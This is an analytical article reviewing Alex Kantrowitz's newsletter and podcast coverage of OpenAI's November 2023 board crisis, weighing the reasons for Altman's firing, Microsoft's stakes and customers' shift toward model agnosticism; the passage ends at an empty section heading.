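# Alex Kantrowitz's coverage of Sam Altman's firing and return at OpenAI, November 2023

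## The five days at OpenAI and what Kantrowitz published

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Wednesday he had the job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were gone. Alex Kantrowitz, a technology journalist who writes the newsletter Big Technology and hosts a podcast of the same name, covered the events as they happened in two short newsletters and several podcast episodes. He wrote mostly about what would come next for Microsoft, for OpenAI's competitors and for the idea that a board could keep a powerful AI company safe, and very little about why the board had acted.

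Kantrowitz works largely alone. He was a senior technology reporter at BuzzFeed News before he went independent, according to Reworked's *Alex Kantrowitz*, and he wrote *Always Day One*, a book about the largest technology companies. He founded the Big Technology newsletter in 2020 and added a podcast that August, promising in *Introducing the Big Technology Podcast* (2020) to bring "what's said in private out into the open". Roush reported in *Kantrowitz expands Big Technology* that the newsletter had more than 145,000 readers when he began selling a premium subscription at $90 a year. He announced the paid tier on 24 October in *Big Technology Is Going Paid With Deeper Coverage and New Features* (2023), a little over three weeks before OpenAI's board fired Altman.

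### A charity in charge of a company

A group that included Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. Because this research is expensive, OpenAI restructured in 2019, adding a commercial company that could raise capital and sell products. The nonprofit's directors kept control. OpenAI (2023), announcing Altman's removal, described the nonprofit as the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities" and added that the independent directors held no equity. The directors were responsible for the mission, had no duty to increase the value of anyone's shares, and could dismiss the chief executive.

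Before the firing, OpenAI's board had six members. Three worked at the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three came from outside. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Sutskever's support gave the three outsiders a majority.

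Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had no seat on its board. It had pledged to invest $13 billion, a good part of it in credits for Azure, its cloud-computing service. Runtime's *Microsoft doubles down on Sam Altman* explained that in return Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's models until the arrival of AGI, but no control over the people who built them. Investment firms such as Sequoia Capital and Thrive Capital had put in billions more and had no one representing them on the board either. At most start-ups of that size, investors would have heard beforehand that the chief executive was being fired, and would probably have had a vote on it.

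### From 17 to 22 November

In a short announcement that Friday, the board said it had concluded after "a deliberative review process" that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its work, and that it no longer had confidence in him. The board gave no example, and O'Brien (2023) noted in *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board* that the directors continued to refuse to give specific reasons. Their silence shaped the first week's coverage, including Kantrowitz's newsletters.

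Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as an employee under her. He quit later that afternoon, as TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman's Removal* reported, and complained that the board had left him out of the decision.

Altman and Brockman spent the weekend negotiating Altman's return with the four remaining directors. Microsoft took part in the talks, but they ended without an agreement. At around 3 a.m. on Monday in New York (midnight in San Francisco), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he had hired both men to run an AI research group. Fortune (2023) reported that morning that the 48-hour saga "seemed to wrap". Meanwhile, the board had replaced Murati with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder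 of the streaming site Twitch.

It was the staff who reopened the matter. In a letter to the board, employees called on the directors to resign and reinstate Altman, and threatened to follow him to Microsoft if they did not. Microsoft said it would take anyone who wanted to come. The count of signatures rose so fast that the published figures differ by the hour of writing:

- On Monday Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board* gave more than 500.
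- Kantrowitz, also on Monday, wrote of more than 500 out of 700 employees. The total was too low, since OpenAI had about 770 people. The true share at that point was nearer two thirds than the five sevenths his figures imply.
- Gordon (2023), in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*, put the number who made the threat on Monday at 700.
- In an interview the next day, transcribed as Rev's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup and What it Means for the Future of AI*, the figure was more than 700 of 770, or about nine in ten.

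Sutskever, one of the four directors who had removed Altman, said he regretted it and joined the call for the board to resign. In a series of interviews on Monday, Nadella left open Altman's return to OpenAI, provided its governance was fixed. Microsoft and the staff had no vote on the board, but together they could leave it in charge of a company with almost no employees.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, San Francisco time, OpenAI announced "an agreement in principle" for Altman to return as chief executive under a new initial board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, would chair it. The other members would be Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only old director to keep a seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Neither Altman nor Brockman got a seat, and Altman also had to face an internal investigation, as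 Meyer (2023) pointed out in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*. Shear, whose tenure had lasted about 72 hours, said he was "deeply pleased".

### What Kantrowitz put out, and when

Kantrowitz first responded on his podcast. That Friday's regular episode had covered Xi Jinping's visit to San Francisco and a Microsoft product event. After the news broke, he recorded a second one, *Emergency Podcast* (2023), with Sharon Goldman, who covered AI for the trade site VentureBeat. Podcast directories date it 18 November, but its show notes describe the firing as happening "today", so the two evidently recorded it on the 17th. The notes already describe the dismissal as a move that would "open new avenues" for OpenAI's competitors, although Altman had not yet moved to another company and nobody outside OpenAI knew what he had done. Kantrowitz then released a solo episode, *What We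 Know About Sam Altman's Ouster, The Morning After* (2023).

On Monday, Kantrowitz published the first newsletter and *Sam Altman To Microsoft, OpenAI In Flux* (2023), an interview with Dan Primack, business editor of the news site Axios. On Wednesday, he published the second newsletter and *Sam Altman Returns to OpenAI. Now What?* (2023), a conversation with Aaron Levie, chief executive of the cloud-storage company Box. Two later episodes returned to the story. *OpenAI's 'Worrying' Q-Star Breakthrough, Google's Culture Problem, Crypto After CZ & SBF* (2023) was a general news round-up. The first two of its twelve topics were Q*, a reported research advance at OpenAI, and whether Altman might lose his job again.

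The last episode, on 29 November, was a panel on two rival movements in Silicon Valley. Effective altruism (EA) aims to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and part of the movement prioritizes catastrophic risk from AI. Supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc) want AI developed as fast as possible. The guests were cryptocurrency industry critic Molly White, internet-culture writer Ryan Broderick, and Deepa Seetharaman, who covered AI for *The Wall Street Journal*.

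| Date | At OpenAI | From Kantrowitz |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 November | Board fires Altman; Murati becomes interim chief executive; Brockman quits | Big Technology Podcast with Sharon Goldman, 24 minutes |
| 18 November | Weekend of talks on Altman's return | Big Technology Podcast, solo, 24 minutes |
| 20 November | Microsoft hires Altman and Brockman; Shear takes over; staff letter | Newsletter in eight items; Big Technology Podcast with Dan Primack, 30 minutes |
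| 22 November | Altman back, new board of three (announced late on the 21st in San Francisco) | Newsletter in six items; Big Technology Podcast with Aaron Levie, 32 minutes |
| 24 November | Altman in post | Big Technology Podcast with the wealth adviser Malcolm Ethridge, 53 minutes |
| 29 November | Altman in post | Big Technology Podcast panel on EA and e/acc, 49 minutes |

That comes to about three and a half hours of audio and two texts of well under a thousand words each.

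### Quick implications

Both newsletters open with a few sentences of news, followed by one-paragraph items, each with a heading and each about a consequence. Kantrowitz published the first, "Eight Quick Implications", when the affair looked finished. He wrote that "the craziest weekend in recent tech memory ended", but added in brackets that Altman might somehow still return.

Most of the eight items follow from the assumption that Altman was going to Microsoft. Kantrowitz expected departures to weaken OpenAI, Microsoft to gain, and other companies to have a temporary opening while Altman built a new team. He thought customers would turn to what he called model agnosticism, building their products so that they could swap one company's AI model for another's. He foresaw a crisis of confidence in AI safety, the work of keeping very capable AI systems from causing serious harm. He also wrote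 about Shear's wish to slow AI research and about investors who were considering writing their stakes down to zero. In the last item, he judged Altman's return to OpenAI "quite unlikely".

Two days later Altman was back, and Kantrowitz had to rework his analysis. In the second newsletter he again covered Microsoft, the competitors, the customers and AI safety. He added items on the hiring of researchers and on OpenAI's influence in Washington, and ended by suggesting that OpenAI might come out of the chaos moving faster. He summarized the settlement by writing that Altman's "counter-coup swept out three board members who sparked his firing". This is accurate but incomplete. It omits the fourth, D'Angelo, who had also taken part in the firing and kept his seat, and it doesn't mention that Sutskever, one of the three, had already changed sides.

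Neither newsletter contains much original reporting. In the first, Kantrowitz quotes Nadella, Shear, the Nvidia scientist Jim Fan and the venture capitalist Sarah Guo. He presents none of these quotations as something said to him, and they read like public posts and statements; he dates Shear's remark to September. The second quotes a post by Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of the AI company Inflection, who commiserated with OpenAI and then invited people to "Come run with us!" It also contains the only evidence in either newsletter that Kantrowitz says he gathered himself. He wrote that founders of start-ups that used OpenAI's models "have already told me they've started work on it this week", where "it" means making their products run on other models. He does not name the founders or say how many there were.

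Other journalists had more material to draw on. Casey Newton opened Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* with a question he had asked Toner on stage less than two months earlier, about whether she would really halt OpenAI's work on AGI. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel used Hao's book research for their article in *The Atlantic*. Willison wrote in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* that their article had details he had not seen anywhere else. Kantrowitz had promised this kind of reporting in his welcome note to Big Technology subscribers, saying he would "make lots of calls" and not rely on publishing in volume.

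That standard is harsh for same-day notes. The board was not explaining its decision, and a writer without a source inside OpenAI could say more about the consequences of the firing than about its cause. The analysis therefore depended on each day's news, and by Wednesday several of Monday's items rested on assumptions that no longer held.

### The texts that survive

Kantrowitz had only just begun charging readers when he sent out both newsletters, and the complete versions open to a wider audience are reprints. TheWrap, a news site about Hollywood and the media business, ran them for its own members as *Sam Altman to Microsoft* and *Sam Altman Returns To OpenAI*. TheWrap regularly ran his columns. It was already carrying them in May 2023, and its *Alex Kantrowitz* page lists him as a contributor with a long series of them. Before that, he had an agreement with the technology publication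 OneZero to syndicate his weekly article, as Talking Biz News reported.

The reprints appear to be faithful. The first three items of the Monday newsletter are free to read in Big Technology's *Sam Altman To Microsoft*, and the reprint differs from them only in copy-editing. It changes "sr. AI scientist" to "Senior AI scientist" and adds a stray "his". The opening paragraph of the Wednesday original, *Sam Altman Returns To OpenAI* (2023), matches the reprint word for word up to the paywall. Kantrowitz also had an article in *Slate*, *The Failed OpenAI Coup Changes Everything*, which may be the Wednesday newsletter under a new headline, but that is unconfirmed.

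The podcasts are much less well documented in writing than the newsletters. There seems to be no publicly available transcript of any of the six episodes, only a few lines of show notes naming the guest and the subjects. The subjects listed for the Levie episode include "How Sam let this happen" and whether anyone should "actually be concerned" about AI safety. According to the panel's notes, the quarrel between EA and e/acc "may have been at the heart of the OpenAI debacle". Only the positions in the two newsletters can safely be attributed to Kantrowitz, because the show notes don't reveal how he would answer the questions they list, and his guests' opinions can't be taken as his own.

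## Why the board fired Altman: safety, commerce and candor

Kantrowitz gave no reason for the firing in either newsletter; on Wednesday he only mentioned an agreement to "investigate what went down". But both newsletters treated the old directors as the people in charge of AI safety, and a reader with no other source could easily have concluded that they fired Altman for moving too fast. Most of the evidence since then suggests that four directors fired him because they had stopped believing what he told them. Some of what he allegedly misled people about was safety procedure, however, so the reader's conclusion would not have been entirely wrong.

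### Safety in Kantrowitz's coverage

In the Monday newsletter, which TheWrap reprinted, Kantrowitz wrote that OpenAI's board "had a mandate to guide the safe development" of AGI. On Wednesday, also in TheWrap, he added that OpenAI had recruited researchers with "a vision and a safety valve", meaning directors who would step in if the work became unsafe. He described the incoming board as "more sympathetic toward accelerating AI development" but did not say how he knew. His only remark about the old directors' motives was a bracketed question about their concerns over harmful AI: "And what if the board's concerns in this area were legitimate?" The board had complained that Altman was not candid but had not announced any concerns about harmful AI.

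Kantrowitz came closer to suggesting a cause in his item on Shear, the new interim chief executive, headed "OpenAI's New CEO Wants To Slow AI Research". He quoted Shear's remark from September that if research was moving at a speed of 10 and a pause would take it to 0, "we should aim for a 1-2 instead". Kantrowitz did not say that the board had fired Altman for wanting to move faster, though a reader might infer it from the choice of Shear.

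Shear had already denied it. After his appointment on Sunday evening, he posted that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* (Meyer, 2023) also quoted his next statement, that he would not have taken the job "without board support for commercializing our awesome models". Kantrowitz left the denial out of both newsletters. He should have included it, though it didn't settle much, because Shear had only just arrived, needed the staff to stay, and did not say what the real reason was. The word "specific" also left room for a more general disagreement.

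Safety became more prominent on the podcast. In the Big Technology Podcast notes for 24 November, Kantrowitz called Q* a "worrying" breakthrough. News reports that week described Q* as a system that could solve some school-level mathematics problems, and suggested that researchers had warned the board about it before the firing. Five days later, the podcast ran a panel on the dispute between effective altruism (EA) and effective accelerationism (e/acc), which its notes said "may" be linked to the firing. Both subjects fitted the theory that cautious directors had tried to stop Altman from moving too fast.

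### Other explanations that week

In *The Atlantic*, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel called Altman's dismissal "the culmination of a power struggle between the company's two ideological extremes", a passage that Goudarzi (2023) quoted in *A tale of two camps*. They described the two extremes as techno-optimists who wanted rapid commercialization and people who saw AI as a threat to humanity's existence.

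Some evidence at the time supported this. Sutskever, the chief scientist, told a staff meeting that removing Altman was necessary "to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity". Some employees took him to mean that Altman was going too fast.

Casey Newton, who reported the remark in Platformer, compared it with the other official explanations. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had told employees that the decision was not a response to malfeasance or to anything in OpenAI's financial, business, safety or security practices. He called it "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". Shear's denial came after that. Newton wrote that "it didn't add up" and concluded that nobody outside yet knew the reason.

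Newton also looked at Altman's outside ventures. Altman was reportedly seeking billions of dollars for a company that would make AI chips. The company might speed up AI development, while OpenAI's mission called for caution. Newton asked what Altman had told the board about this, and when. By asking this, he connected safety with candor and came closer than Kantrowitz to what witnesses later described.

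### A breakdown in trust

The investigation Kantrowitz mentioned became a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which started in December 2023, went through more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The lawyers attributed the firing to a "loss of trust" between the old board and Altman. They ruled out several other causes: worries about product safety or security, about how fast OpenAI was developing its technology, about its finances, and about what it had told investors, customers and partners. Lightcap had given employees a very similar list of ruled-out causes the day after the firing.

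WilmerHale also concluded that the board's public statement, which complained about Altman's candor, accurately described its reasons for firing him. This finding doesn't settle whether the directors were right. The lawyers also found that the directors had the discretion to fire Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

Gerut (2024) pointed out in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that the summary did not explain what had destroyed the trust. Ronan Farrow, who investigated Altman for *The New Yorker* with Andrew Marantz, said in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth* that the lawyers had delivered their findings only in oral briefings. He added that Altman had helped install the two directors who oversaw the review. Without a written report, outsiders can't tell what the lawyers counted as a concern about "product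 safety".

The former directors have described the same loss of trust in more detail. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) covers Helen Toner's first long interview about the firing, in May 2024. Toner said that Altman had withheld information for years and that the directors learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched. Eventually, she said, all four "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". She rejected the idea that a technical advance had frightened the board.

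Sutskever's testimony also counts against the Q* theory. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he testified under oath on 1 October 2025 that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year before the firing, but had held back because too many directors were friendly with Altman. A breakthrough in the autumn of 2023 can't explain a wish that was already a year old, though it could have affected the timing.

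He gave that deposition in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who accuses Altman, Greg Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit's mission. The case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported that Toner told the jury by video that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". According to Piedmont Exedra, Tasha McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns": lies, resistance to oversight, and complaints from senior managers. Altman rejected the testimony depicting him as dishonest.

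These witnesses were not neutral. Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that led to the loss of their board seats, and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) noted that Musk's lawyers used former insiders' testimony to attack Altman's credibility. Even so, the witnesses' account matches the board's announcement of 17 November 2023. Toner and McCauley also did not claim to have stopped a dangerous product, though that could have made them look heroic.

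### What Altman allegedly misstated

Keach Hagey of *The Wall Street Journal* supplied much of the detail in a March 2025 book excerpt. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the excerpt, describes the main episodes involving the Deployment Safety Board, a joint committee of OpenAI and Microsoft that reviewed risky releases and was separate from the nonprofit board. In winter 2022 Altman told the directors that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.

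The board also learned, on a matter unrelated to safety, that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which held $175 million. A director came across the first sign of trouble with the fund by chance in the summer of 2023, according to Futurism's *Trial by Fire*. The board took months to learn that Altman owned it. Altman said he did not benefit from the fund.

Meanwhile, Sutskever was gathering evidence for the three outside directors. In a 52-page memo, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions about his removal "disappear".

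One section concerned an allegation that Altman had told Murati the legal department saw no need for a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. In *OpenAI #12*, AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz recounts Hagey's reporting that the company's top lawyer denied saying this. Murati later testified that Altman had been untruthful about whether the model needed review, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*.

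| Allegation against Altman | Who made or reported it | Connection with safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He overstated how many GPT-4 enhancements the safety committee had approved | Hagey, on Toner's discovery | Direct |
| He did not tell directors about the unapproved test in India | Hagey | Direct |
| He misreported the lawyers' view on reviewing GPT-4 Turbo | Murati; Sutskever, relying on Murati | Direct |
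| He did not tell directors beforehand about ChatGPT | Toner | Indirect: they could not oversee a launch they did not know about |
| He falsely told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board | Hagey | Indirect: the quarrel began with Toner's paper on AI safety |
| He concealed his ownership of the startup fund | Toner; Hagey | None |
| He told Sutskever and another researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run | Sutskever | None |

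The accounts are less independent of one another than their number suggests. Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, Sutskever admitted that he had not checked the Turbo story with the legal chief involved. He did not know whether the model had gone through review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", although no new facts had changed his view. His memo and Murati's testimony about Turbo are therefore effectively one source, partly supported by the legal chief's denial. Toner's discovery about the GPT-4 enhancements is separate evidence.

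Farrow and Marantz added to the evidence in April 2026, interviewing more than 100 people and obtaining over 200 pages of documents, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. They also drew on memos by Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI and co-founded its rival Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quoted their description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Some of their sources worried about such conduct because of the dangers of AI, while others thought it would be intolerable in the head of any large company. Altman told Farrow that the trait came from wanting to please people and avoid conflict, and that he had at least partly moved past it.

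### Where safety and candor overlap

OpenAI's directors depended on managers to tell them whether the company was following its own safety rules. Toner said in the May 2024 interview that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not judge how well those processes worked. A director could object to this even while considering every released model harmless.

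GPT-4 Turbo is the clearest case. Mowshowitz thought that skipping the review "was not crazy", but that lying about the lawyer's opinion was a serious offense. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk, similarly told the jury that a board could not accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and falsely claiming that it needed none, even if the model later proved safe. Schizer was assuming that Musk's lawyers would prove those facts.

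On this reading, the WilmerHale summary and the later testimony are compatible. The directors may have fired Altman partly because they could not rely on his reports about safety, even if they did not object to any product or to the speed of the work.

The ideological explanation persists in Hao's 2025 book, *Empire of AI*, which attributes the firing to a rift over OpenAI's direction, according to Big Think. Some evidence supports it. Sutskever told three directors that he did not think Altman was "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI", according to Hao's reporting, quoted in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* He also testified that on the weekend after the firing the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed it, and remembered Toner as the most supportive. Because the talks came after the firing, they are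 weak evidence of its cause, but they do suggest that the outside directors were willing to hand OpenAI to a competitor whose approach to safety Toner had praised in print.

Mowshowitz disagrees and calls the story about safety and effective altruism a false narrative spread by Altman's allies. He is right that nobody has identified a specific dispute over speed or danger that led to the vote. He goes too far if he means that safety was irrelevant, since a board with a duty to keep AGI safe had more reason than most to care whether its chief executive told the truth about safety reviews. But the hidden ownership of the fund and the feuds among executives would have troubled the directors of an ordinary software company too.

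## Microsoft, OpenAI's customers and its rivals

On Monday Kantrowitz thought Microsoft had won because Altman was going to work there, but by Wednesday he thought the company had escaped a disaster because Altman wasn't joining after all. His argument about OpenAI's customers changed much less in that time and has held up better.

### Two verdicts on Microsoft

In "Microsoft Wins Big", Monday's item in the newsletter that TheWrap reprinted, Kantrowitz argued that Microsoft would benefit because Altman would report to Nadella "without a non-profit arm telling him what to do". Altman could train his next model on as much of Azure's computing power as he liked, and Microsoft could build the result into its own products more easily. The only drawback Kantrowitz mentioned was the time the new team would need to train a model from scratch.

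Others read the news the same way. On Monday afternoon Jones (2023), in *Satya Nadella added $63 billion in market value for Microsoft*, wrote that OpenAI looked like "an empty shell". Runtime wrote that Microsoft could gain control of the people who built the models while keeping its rights to whatever remained at OpenAI. But unlike Kantrowitz, Runtime also expressed doubt, calling the hiring "an enormous leap of faith" because the board had still not explained why it distrusted Altman.

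Kantrowitz thought Altman's return to OpenAI "quite unlikely" because Microsoft had announced it was hiring him and the stock market had opened, so any further change would make Microsoft look unstable. But he also wrote that "nothing should shock at this point", and the Big Technology Podcast notes for that day refer to Altman's "apparent move".

Nadella had given Kantrowitz reason to hedge more. In the post announcing the hiring, reproduced in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023), Nadella began by committing to the OpenAI partnership and said he looked forward to working with Shear. Late on Monday afternoon, CNBC (2023) asked Nadella whether OpenAI's staff would stay or come to Microsoft, and he said he was "open to both options". Kantrowitz had probably sent his newsletter by then, but he wrote it after Nadella's post was public.

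On Wednesday Kantrowitz called Altman's return "the least bad option" for Microsoft. In the second newsletter, which also ran in TheWrap, he wrote that some 18,000 Microsoft customers used OpenAI's models through Azure and that OpenAI's disintegration "would've left them scrambling". Microsoft could not have both hired the entire staff and kept that service running.

If that is right, Microsoft had not won big on Monday. Each engineer who followed Altman would have strengthened Microsoft's new laboratory but weakened the supplier its customers relied on, and Monday's item covered only the first effect. Kantrowitz kept a little of his earlier verdict, adding that having Altman in-house "would've paid dividends over time". He could reasonably hold that the move was dangerous in the short term and beneficial in the long term, but he had not taken that position on Monday.

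Some of the change came from new events. When Kantrowitz wrote Monday's newsletter, the staff letter was still gathering signatures, and he could not have known that the board would give way. But he could have worked out the rest by then. Nadella had given investors the 18,000 figure on the 24 October earnings call (Microsoft, 2023). Kantrowitz also wrote in the newsletter that departures, "whether it's hundreds or dozens", would hamper OpenAI's ability to function, but he put this in a separate item from Microsoft's victory and did not connect the two.

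Kantrowitz's argument on Wednesday also has a weak point. He cited nobody for the claim that Microsoft could not have kept the service going, and Nadella said the opposite that week. In *Satya Nadella on hiring Sam Altman* (2023), an interview with the journalist Kara Swisher, Nadella said that customers need not worry even "if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow", because Microsoft had the rights, people, computing power and data to continue. He had an obvious motive to reassure them, but running existing models is much easier than inventing their successors, and Azure already hosted copies of OpenAI's. Microsoft could probably have kept GPT-4 available for some time, but it might not have been able to replace OpenAI's research, and Kantrowitz did not distinguish between the two.

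Court records from Musk's lawsuit later showed that by Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., to support Altman, according to the technology site GeekWire. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's team and matching their pay and unvested shares would cost roughly $25 billion. Nadella said in his deposition that hiring Altman was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that seeing the staff go to competitors would have been worse. He told the jury in May 2026 that he "wanted to hang on to the band", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*.

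So by Nadella's account, Monday's "big win" was a fallback. Microsoft was a defendant in the case, so he had a reason to play down any wish to take over OpenAI, but his remarks during the crisis also support this account.

Meyer was more enthusiastic than Kantrowitz that Wednesday. He called the outcome "pretty ideal" for Microsoft because antitrust regulators might have treated the hiring of OpenAI's whole staff as a kind of merger. Kantrowitz did not mention antitrust in either newsletter, though it was another drawback of the earlier outcome, which he had first called a win.

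### Microsoft's seat, and its influence

Kantrowitz noted on Wednesday that Microsoft still had no seat on OpenAI's board. He expected the board to grow to as many as nine members, "likely including someone from Microsoft". A week later, Altman and Taylor announced in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* that Microsoft would get a non-voting observer on the board.

Microsoft gave up its observer seat in July 2024. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024), it said that the new board had made "significant progress" and that the role was no longer necessary. Axios added that the withdrawal removed a possible antitrust objection. *Microsoft and Apple abandon board roles at OpenAI amid increasing regulatory scrutiny* (Bass, 2024) also linked the withdrawal to antitrust concerns and reported that Apple had dropped its own plan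 for a board role. Kantrowitz's forecast was therefore right for about eight months, and only in a weak form.

However, Microsoft had more influence than its seat suggested. On 21 November, while the new board was still being negotiated, Altman texted Nadella and other Microsoft executives to ask about possible directors. Nadella answered "No" to one name, and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, gave another a "Strong strong no". GeekWire called this "something closer to a shadow veto".

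At the trial, as GeekWire also reported, Nadella said he had objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. He said that OpenAI's people had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. One person he suggested, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, later became a director. Kantrowitz could not have seen these messages, but they suggest the missing seat was less of a problem for Microsoft than he supposed.

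He also predicted that OpenAI would "work more closely with Microsoft", with fewer obstacles. Financially it did, committing in 2025 to buy $250 billion of Azure services. But days after completing its restructuring that October, it signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Azure's main competitor. In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement again, making Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology non-exclusive and letting OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI (2026) still described Microsoft as its "primary cloud partner".

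### Model agnosticism

Kantrowitz made his customer argument on Monday, under the heading "Welcome to the Era of Model Agnosticism", and repeated it on Wednesday with more confidence. It has four steps:

1. Companies had built products on GPT-4 and assumed they could depend on OpenAI, which then "almost evaporated in a weekend".
2. Those companies would make contingency plans, even though the model itself still worked.
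3. They would redesign their products to run on any model, so that they could replace OpenAI with "Anthropic or any other competitor".
4. Competition would increase, and some rival would "exploit the moment and rise".

The argument did not depend on where Altman ended up, because a customer who had spent a weekend fearing the loss of a supplier would remember it. Other quick analyses did not hold up as well. After Altman's return, *The End of OpenAI Hegemony*, published by Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, carried a note that most of its analysis was "now invalid".

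Kantrowitz's one piece of original reporting is that unnamed founders told him they had begun this work, which supports the second and third steps. Other reporters found the same on a larger scale. The Information's *OpenAI's Customers Consider Defecting to Anthropic, Microsoft, Google* reported that more than 100 OpenAI customers contacted Anthropic over the weekend, and that others approached Google Cloud and the start-up Cohere. Wahba (2023) noted in *What OpenAI customers should do amid potential staff mutiny* that AWS had set up a team to answer OpenAI customers' questions.

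The Information reported that many customers were also considering Microsoft's Azure, where they could use copies of the same OpenAI models. Some of the business that Kantrowitz expected OpenAI's competitors to win could therefore have gone to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer. He does not mention this possibility in his items on Microsoft or on customers.

The fullest account came in January 2024, when Tom Dotan of *The Wall Street Journal* interviewed business customers for *OpenAI Turmoil Pushes Customers to Diversify*. After the crisis, senior leaders at Walmart reminded some technical staff to use the company's internal platform, which could switch between models, instead of going directly to OpenAI. The head of Aviatrix, a networking company, immediately checked that its AI tools did not depend on OpenAI alone. "We're still using ChatGPT," he said, but he was more comfortable knowing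 the company was not tied to it.

Both companies had alternatives before the board fired Altman. Dotan wrote that the crisis "reinforced a trend", since businesses had already been looking for several suppliers and for cheaper, more specialized models. Kantrowitz presented this existing trend as the start of an era, although he was right that the crisis strengthened it. Some of the evidence for that effect comes from companies that stood to profit from it. Cohere, which reported a "spike in enterprise inquiries", sells models, and the marketing company Blueshift sells software that can switch between them.

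In his message of 29 November, Altman told employees that "we did not lose a single customer". If true, this contradicts the prospect of an exodus, which The Information had raised. Kantrowitz had instead predicted that customers would become able to leave, and a company that signs a second contract with Anthropic, or rewrites its software so that it could, is still an OpenAI customer. Altman's count also covered less than two weeks and did not measure how much each customer was spending or where its next project would go. Dotan found no companies dropping OpenAI outright, but thought that moving even some future work elsewhere could erode its lead.

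Kantrowitz did not argue for the fourth step, and it does not follow from the third. A customer who can easily replace OpenAI with Anthropic can just as easily switch back, so interchangeable models weaken every supplier's hold on its customers, not only OpenAI's. Switching also takes work, since developers may have to rewrite instructions for the new model and test the product again. The notes for the Big Technology Podcast's Levie episode list "the downsides of switching off of OpenAI" as a topic, but that day's newsletter does not discuss them.

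### Microsoft as a customer of Anthropic

Microsoft later did what Kantrowitz had advised OpenAI's customers to do. In September 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that it was adding Anthropic's models to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software, while continuing to use OpenAI's. Users could choose Claude for Copilot's research agent, and companies could build their own agents with it.

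Directions on Microsoft (2025), a service that analyzes the company, described two competing explanations in the press. Some reports said Claude had outperformed OpenAI's models in Microsoft's own tests, while others said Microsoft wanted to depend less on OpenAI. Only the second explanation resembles Kantrowitz's argument. By then, nearly two years had passed since the firing, and there had been a great deal of friction between the companies.

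Microsoft's newer product, Copilot Cowork, doesn't look model-agnostic. In an introductory note to Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, the interviewer reported finding no documentation that it could run on models from anyone but Anthropic. If it couldn't, Microsoft had added a second supplier and then built a product that depended on it.

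### Which rivals rose

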